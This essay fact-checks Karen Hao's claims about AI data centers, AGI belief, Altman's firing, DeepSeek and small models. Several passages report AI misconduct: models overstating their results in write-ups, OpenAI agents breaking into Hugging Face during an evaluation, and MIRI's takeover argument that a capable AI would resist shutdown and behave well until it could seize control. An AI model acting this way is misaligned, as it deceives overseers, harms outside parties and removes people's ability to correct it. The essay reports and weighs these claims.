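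She also cited a May 2025 Bloomberg analysis for the claim that two-thirds of new data centers worldwide are going to places without access to fresh water. The figure appears to cover new data centers in the United States rather than worldwide. It also refers to areas of high water stress, where demand is high relative to supply. People in such areas, including Phoenix, usually do have running water. Masley cites an estimate that data centers in the county around Phoenix would use 905 million gallons in 2025, or 0.12% of the county's water, while golf courses use nearly 4%.

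Hao's broader point, that location matters as much as total water use, is sound. Fengqi You, a Cornell engineer who studies where to put data centers, told WIRED that their water use was not a nationwide crisis but would be a big problem in places already short of water.

Hao relied on a McKinsey report for her energy figure. She said that within five years the world would have to add two to six times as much energy as California uses in a year. She repeated the figure in an interview with the climate news outlet Drilled. The comparison makes sense only for electricity, since California's total energy use, including gasoline and heating, is several times its electricity use. The state uses about 280 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, so the range is roughly 560 to 1,700 terawatt-hours.

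In its central forecast of April 2025, the International Energy Agency expected data centers' electricity use to grow from about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 to 945 in 2030, an increase of nearly twice California's annual electricity use. The low end of Hao's range is close to this mainstream forecast, while the high end is about three times as large. The agency also expected renewable sources to meet nearly half of the growth, which casts doubt on her statement that fossil fuels would mostly supply it. Altman's Senate testimony supports her statement for the near term. He said the answer was probably more natural gas, with nuclear power to follow.

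### The gas turbines in Memphis

Hao's clearest example of local pollution is Colossus, the supercomputer that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee. She said around 35 unlicensed gas turbines were powering it and emitting thousands of tons of toxic pollutants in an area that had long lacked clean air. The turbine count came from aerial images that the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal group opposing the project, had published that spring. The group estimated that the turbines could emit 1,200 to 2,000 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year, so "thousands of tons" is at the top of its range.

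"Unlicensed" was accurate, but the two sides disagreed about whether xAI needed a license. The company and local officials treated the turbines as temporary equipment that could run for up to a year without a permit. The law center said the Clean Air Act allowed no such exception. In July 2025, a month after the interview, the county health department issued a permit for 15 turbines. A photograph published with Tech Policy Press's interview with the law center shows opponents still protesting at a meeting of the county's air pollution board that December.

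Residents told The New Republic that the unpermitted turbines in Memphis eventually went away, but that xAI then set up turbines just across the state line in Mississippi. If so, the protests moved some of the pollution rather than ending it. Memphis supports Hao's case better than Cerrillos in one respect, because the turbines ran, while the Chilean data center never used any water.

### Opposition since the interview

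By the time Hao returned to Democracy Now! on May 22, 2026, local resistance to data centers had become a national issue in the United States. She said the resistance crossed party lines because people struggling to pay their bills saw the buildings as a physical sign of inequality. In her account, data centers use energy and fresh water and push up utility prices, all to make a few billionaires richer. She also said that more than $100 billion in projects had stalled, but she named no source, and "stalled" could mean anything from a short delay to a cancellation.

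KQED cites a poll in which seven in ten Americans said they would oppose a data center in their community. In April 2026 a utility authority near Detroit paused new water and sewer services for data centers for a year, which blocked a project by the University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory. Fortune (2026) reported in June that towns in Ohio, Wisconsin, Maryland, Nevada and California had put construction bans, tax incentives or zoning rules to a local vote.

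Besides water use, opponents of data centers object to pollution, rising utility bills, and the opaque deals and tax breaks that local officials give companies, according to KQED. Their case therefore doesn't depend on Hao's figures being right. Voters asked about a construction ban can refuse data centers directly, whereas the residents of Cerrillos needed a court case that lasted more than three years.

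## Belief in AGI, and whether AI needed such scale

Companies justify the burdens they place on workers and neighborhoods by pointing to the benefits of AGI. Hao thinks they have no scientific basis for promising it. She told Goodman that "quasi-religious" movements had grown up around the idea, and Democracy Now! put the phrase in the headline of its July 2026 rebroadcast, *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the "Quasi-Religious" Push*. She says the appeal to faith came partly from Altman. In a 2013 blog post, he quoted a saying that the most successful people build religions, and wrote that founding a company was a good way to do it. She says that when he later lacked the money to compete with Google for researchers, he recruited them by offering a mission.

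This may well explain how OpenAI recruited people, but a belief that helps recruitment can still be true. Hao's phrase also covers several claims, and the events of 2026 have weakened some much more than others.

### The missing definition

Hao says scientists have tried to recreate human intelligence in computers since the 1950s without agreeing on what intelligence is. So they have no good way to tell whether they have succeeded, and a company can define the goal to suit itself. In Scientific American's *OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, she calls AI and AGI "inherently unmoored concepts".

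OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work rather than intelligence, but it doesn't specify how to count that work. A system might do nine-tenths of the tasks in an office and still fail at the ones that matter most. In December 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had privately agreed on a very different test, under which AGI would be achieved once OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. This is an example of the flexibility Hao complains about.

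Her point about definitions is still valid. But people can measure what a system does without agreeing on what to call it, so the lack of a definition is weak evidence about how capable AI will become.

### The evidence since the interview

Hao also said there was no scientific evidence that anyone could develop AGI. She told Scientific American that about 75% of long-standing AI researchers outside industry did not think the field was on the path to it. She appears to mean a survey published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Someone could give that answer and still expect AGI from a new method, so the survey supports her doubts about scale better than her doubts about AGI.

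AI has since done things that few people expected so soon. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, according to the company's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with AI, followed in November. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. The models could not have copied these proofs from their training data. Hao accurately describes a neural network as a statistical engine, but her description gives a poor idea of what such an engine can do.

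AI also seems to be speeding up its own development. METR examined this in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR mainly concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI itself probably caused most of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take part of the case on trust, which is uncomfortably close to Hao's complaint.

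Models did poorly on other tests. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models overstated their results in their write-ups. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* reports that the length of task models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. But METR found a similar weakness in November. Its staff judged none of the evaluations that models designed useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

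One likely reason for the difference is reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. It works best when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between the two kinds of task, although they call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly.

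Hao's claim that there is no evidence is therefore out of date. But the evidence for AGI in OpenAI's sense is still incomplete, because much paid work, including that of managers, teachers and nurses, depends on judgments that nobody can check the way they would check a proof.

### What boomers and doomers expect

Hao calls people who expect AGI to bring utopia "boomers" and those who expect it to destroy humanity "doomers". She says neither group can explain how the future it predicts would come about. One boomer told her everything would become perfect after AGI. When she asked how AGI would feed people who have no food now, he wasn't sure. He eventually suggested cash payments but didn't know who would make them.

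Some optimists have given better answers in print. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. He says he is less confident that it would reduce poverty in poor countries, so his case is still weak on Hao's question about food.

Her account of the doomers is less fair. She says they believe that the brain is entirely computational, that machines would learn quickly by communicating perfectly with one another, and that no species has ever ruled a superior one. The best-known version of their case is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. The book came out in September 2025, after the interview, but Yudkowsky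 had made similar arguments for years. Its central claim, quoted in The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn*, is that if any group builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die".

MIRI's *The Problem* sets out the reasoning step by step:

1. AI will not stop at the human level. AlphaGo Zero, a system for the board game Go, needed three days to go from no knowledge of the game to beating any human, and transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire.
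2. A system that can finish long, difficult tasks has to keep pursuing an objective when something gets in its way. This requires no humanlike desires. A chess program pursues a win relentlessly without wanting anything.
3. Developers cannot reliably choose the objective. They train a network until it behaves well, without knowing what goals produce the behavior. Evolution "trained" humans to reproduce, and they ended up with a taste for sweet and fatty food that now leads them to junk food.
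4. Almost any objective is easier to achieve with more resources and no interference. A sufficiently capable system would therefore take what people need to live and prevent them from shutting it down.

None of these steps needs perfect communication, a law about species, or consciousness, which Hao included in her summary of the doomers' view in KQED's *The World of AI*. She also asked on air how such beings would get control of the physical world without bodies. This is a good question, and doomers have tried to answer it. *Resources for Chapter 6*, an online supplement to the book, lists it among the questions the chapter covers. An older essay by Holden Karnofsky, *AI could defeat all of us combined*, compares AI systems to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who attack human civilization using only the internet. Others doubt that this would be enough. In Asterisk's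 *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the participants discuss whether today's humanoid robots are of little use because of their bodies or their brains.

The third step seems the most doubtful. Developers can test and retrain a model many times, which makes training more controlled than evolution. MIRI replies that a capable system could behave well until it had a real chance to take over, so safe tests would reveal little. If so, no safe experiment could settle the question in advance, which gives some support to Hao's talk of faith. Even people who accept much of the argument disagree widely about the risk. MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments act aggressively. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who shares many of their worries, has given figures from 10% within 20 years to more than 50%.

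### Who should control AGI

Hao says both camps conclude that they must control the technology themselves. This fits what the people who run AI companies have done. On the broadcast, she pointed out that Elon Musk, Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati all left OpenAI and founded rivals.

It does not fit Yudkowsky and Soares, who want nobody to build superintelligence. MIRI explicitly rejects the idea that the "right" people should get there before the "wrong" ones. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published with the book, would have every country ban training runs of more than 10^24 calculations and would have an international agency monitor the larger clusters of chips. The agency would have great power, and its 15-member council would include permanent seats for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, so one can still object that the plan is undemocratic. But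 it would take control away from the companies Hao criticizes.

Her main example of the conflict between the camps is Altman's firing. In her account, boomers and doomers at OpenAI each thought Altman was on their side. The board leaned toward the doomers and began to doubt him. It also found inconsistencies in what he had told it, including about who owned certain entities. It dismissed him on November 17, 2023. Microsoft, investors and employees depended on him for money, and many employees were waiting for a share sale that could have earned some of them millions. Almost all of the company's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, and he returned within five days.

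Complaints about Altman's honesty may have mattered more than ideology. The board said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid". Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced him, denied that a disagreement over safety was the reason for the removal. Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed him, later said that he had withheld information about the release of ChatGPT and his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund. A law firm later reviewed the matter and found that his conduct did not require his removal. Hao includes both causes, but a viewer could easily conclude that the board had acted mainly on a belief about AGI.

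### Future dangers and present harms

Hao argues that talk of future dangers has been politically useful to Altman. She says that when senators asked him in 2023 about jobs, copyright and the environment, he told them to worry instead about rogue systems escaping from data centers. She delivers his reply as if quoting him, but in her own words. According to Hao, the senators all then turned to future regulation.

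At the May 16, 2023 hearing, Altman did propose licensing models above a certain level of capability, and he mentioned models that could copy themselves out of their developers' control. But he also told senators that AI would eliminate some jobs and that he was worried about election disinformation, and they continued to ask about copyright and local news. Congress never created the licensing system, but it did act on a present harm by passing the Take It Down Act, which covers sexual deepfakes and which Trump signed in May 2025. Hao is right that Altman's position changed conveniently, since by 2025 he was asking for light regulation. That casts doubt on his motives, but it doesn't show that the dangers are imaginary, and Hinton and MIRI, who also warn of them, have no AI products to protect from regulators.

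In the KQED interview, Hao said she did not think AI would go rogue and that no scientific evidence supported the claim. Reveal's *The Race to Stop AI's Threats to Democracy* (2025) summarizes her view as a contrast between science-fiction threats and real risks that are already here. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation.

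After this incident, loss of control is no longer entirely speculative. The incident was far less serious than human extinction, and it doesn't establish the later steps in the doomers' argument. But it harmed an outside company that had never agreed to bear the risk, which is the pattern Hao describes in Kenya and Chile. Her argument about power would have been stronger if she had included unsafe systems among the burdens that AI companies impose on others.

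### DeepSeek's $6 million

Even if AGI is possible, companies might not need enormous data centers to pursue it. Hao says that OpenAI's executives decided within a year and a half of founding the company that they "had to" scale up, and the quotation marks are hers. Her main evidence that they had a choice is DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory backed by the hedge fund High-Flyer. She says it matched American models with about a hundredth of the computing resources, energy and data, and trained a model for around $6 million.

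The figure comes from DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model, published in December 2024. The final training run took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. According to the report, this sum excludes earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out salaries and the cost of buying the chips, so it isn't comparable with the full cost of developing a model.

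Meta's Llama 3.1, a similarly capable American model from the same year, is a more informative comparison. Its largest version took about 30.8 million chip-hours to train, 11 times as many as V3. That is a large reduction, though much less than a hundredfold. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), only slightly fewer than the approximately 15 trillion Meta used.

DeepSeek may also have benefited indirectly from its rivals' spending through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026) that Chinese officials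 have defended distillation as a standard technique, and that people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one of several factors in their progress. DeepSeek said in 2025 that it did not deliberately train its reasoning model on OpenAI's outputs, but that web pages in its training data contained AI-generated text. To the extent that distillation did help, it depended on someone else building the larger model first.

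DeepSeek's work does support Hao on one important point. The company trained V3 on 2,048 chips, so a competitive model in 2024 did not need hundreds of thousands. But V3 is a general-purpose chatbot model trained on a vast amount of text, much of it from the internet. It is a cheaper version of the strategy she criticizes and doesn't resemble the small, carefully trained models she would like to see.

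### Te Hiku Media and AlphaFold

Her other two examples are much closer to that ideal. Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in New Zealand, wanted to transcribe archive recordings for people learning Māori. It asked the community whether they wanted an AI tool, then asked people to donate recordings and explained how it would use and protect them. In her 2022 article for MIT Technology Review, Hao reported that about 2,500 people recorded 310 hours of speech in ten days, and that the first model was 86% accurate.

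Te Hiku's project is a good model of consent. It is weaker evidence that a few hundred hours of recordings are enough, because Te Hiku used them to adapt an existing open-source model from the Mozilla Foundation. Small projects can often succeed with little data because someone else has already done the expensive general training. Te Hiku has also criticized OpenAI for training its speech recognition system, Whisper, on Māori audio from the web without the community's permission, so the disagreement is about ownership as well as scale.

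AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind built to predict the shapes of proteins, is Hao's best example. DeepMind trained the 2020 version on about 170,000 known protein structures, along with large databases of protein sequences. It used the equivalent of 100 to 200 graphics chips for a few weeks, which fits Hao's description of a "relatively modest number". Two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Even the doomers would probably allow AlphaFold, because a rough estimate from the hardware puts its training below 10^22 calculations, a level at which the draft treaty requires no approval. The treaty also allows exceptions for medical technology.

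AlphaFold learned from protein structures that scientists had worked out over decades in the laboratory and shared in a public database. Few other problems have such a record of correct answers. Hao says that DeepMind built AlphaFold before it got caught up in the race for AGI, but DeepMind had pursued general intelligence since its founding in 2010. Google could pay for both that research and AlphaFold.

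Small models work well when the task is narrow and good examples exist, as with transcribing speech, predicting protein shapes or finding tumors on scans. They cannot discuss whatever subject a user raises, or write a program and then explain it to a customer. Specialized systems can also lose their lead. In 2024, two DeepMind systems built for mathematics reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and a year later general-purpose language models from OpenAI and Google reached gold. A government could reasonably prefer many systems like AlphaFold to one like ChatGPT, but it would give up ChatGPT's range of abilities.

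### How much scale was necessary

OpenAI's decision to scale up began as a bet. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a 2020 OpenAI paper whose lead author was the physicist Jared Kaplan, provided the best early evidence for it. The paper measured a model's loss, which is lower when the model predicts text better. Loss fell roughly in proportion to computation raised to the power of −0.05, so ten times as much computation reduced it by about 11%. The gain was small but very dependable, while nobody could promise that someone would find a better algorithm.

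Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, gives Hao some support in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), where he writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train, less than outsiders had typically estimated. Oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, gives examples. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss after the first stage of training but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which loss does not capture.

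But 10^26 is still about 30 times the computation that DeepSeek's published figures imply for V3, and at least 10,000 times what AlphaFold needed. Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to find better algorithms. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × computing^0.45. In this model, doubling labor alone speeds up progress by 46%, while doubling both doubles it. After accounting for Anthropic's growing supply of chips, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the company's acceleration to AI, compared with METR's estimate of 80%. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, adds that some algorithms may only become useful in very large training runs.

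OpenAI could have chosen to build smaller systems, as Hao says, and DeepSeek showed that even general-purpose models could be much cheaper. It is much less clear that anyone could have reached the abilities of 2026 models without large-scale computing at some stage. Better algorithms may not reduce the demand for data centers, since a company that can train a model for half the price can spend the savings on more experiments.
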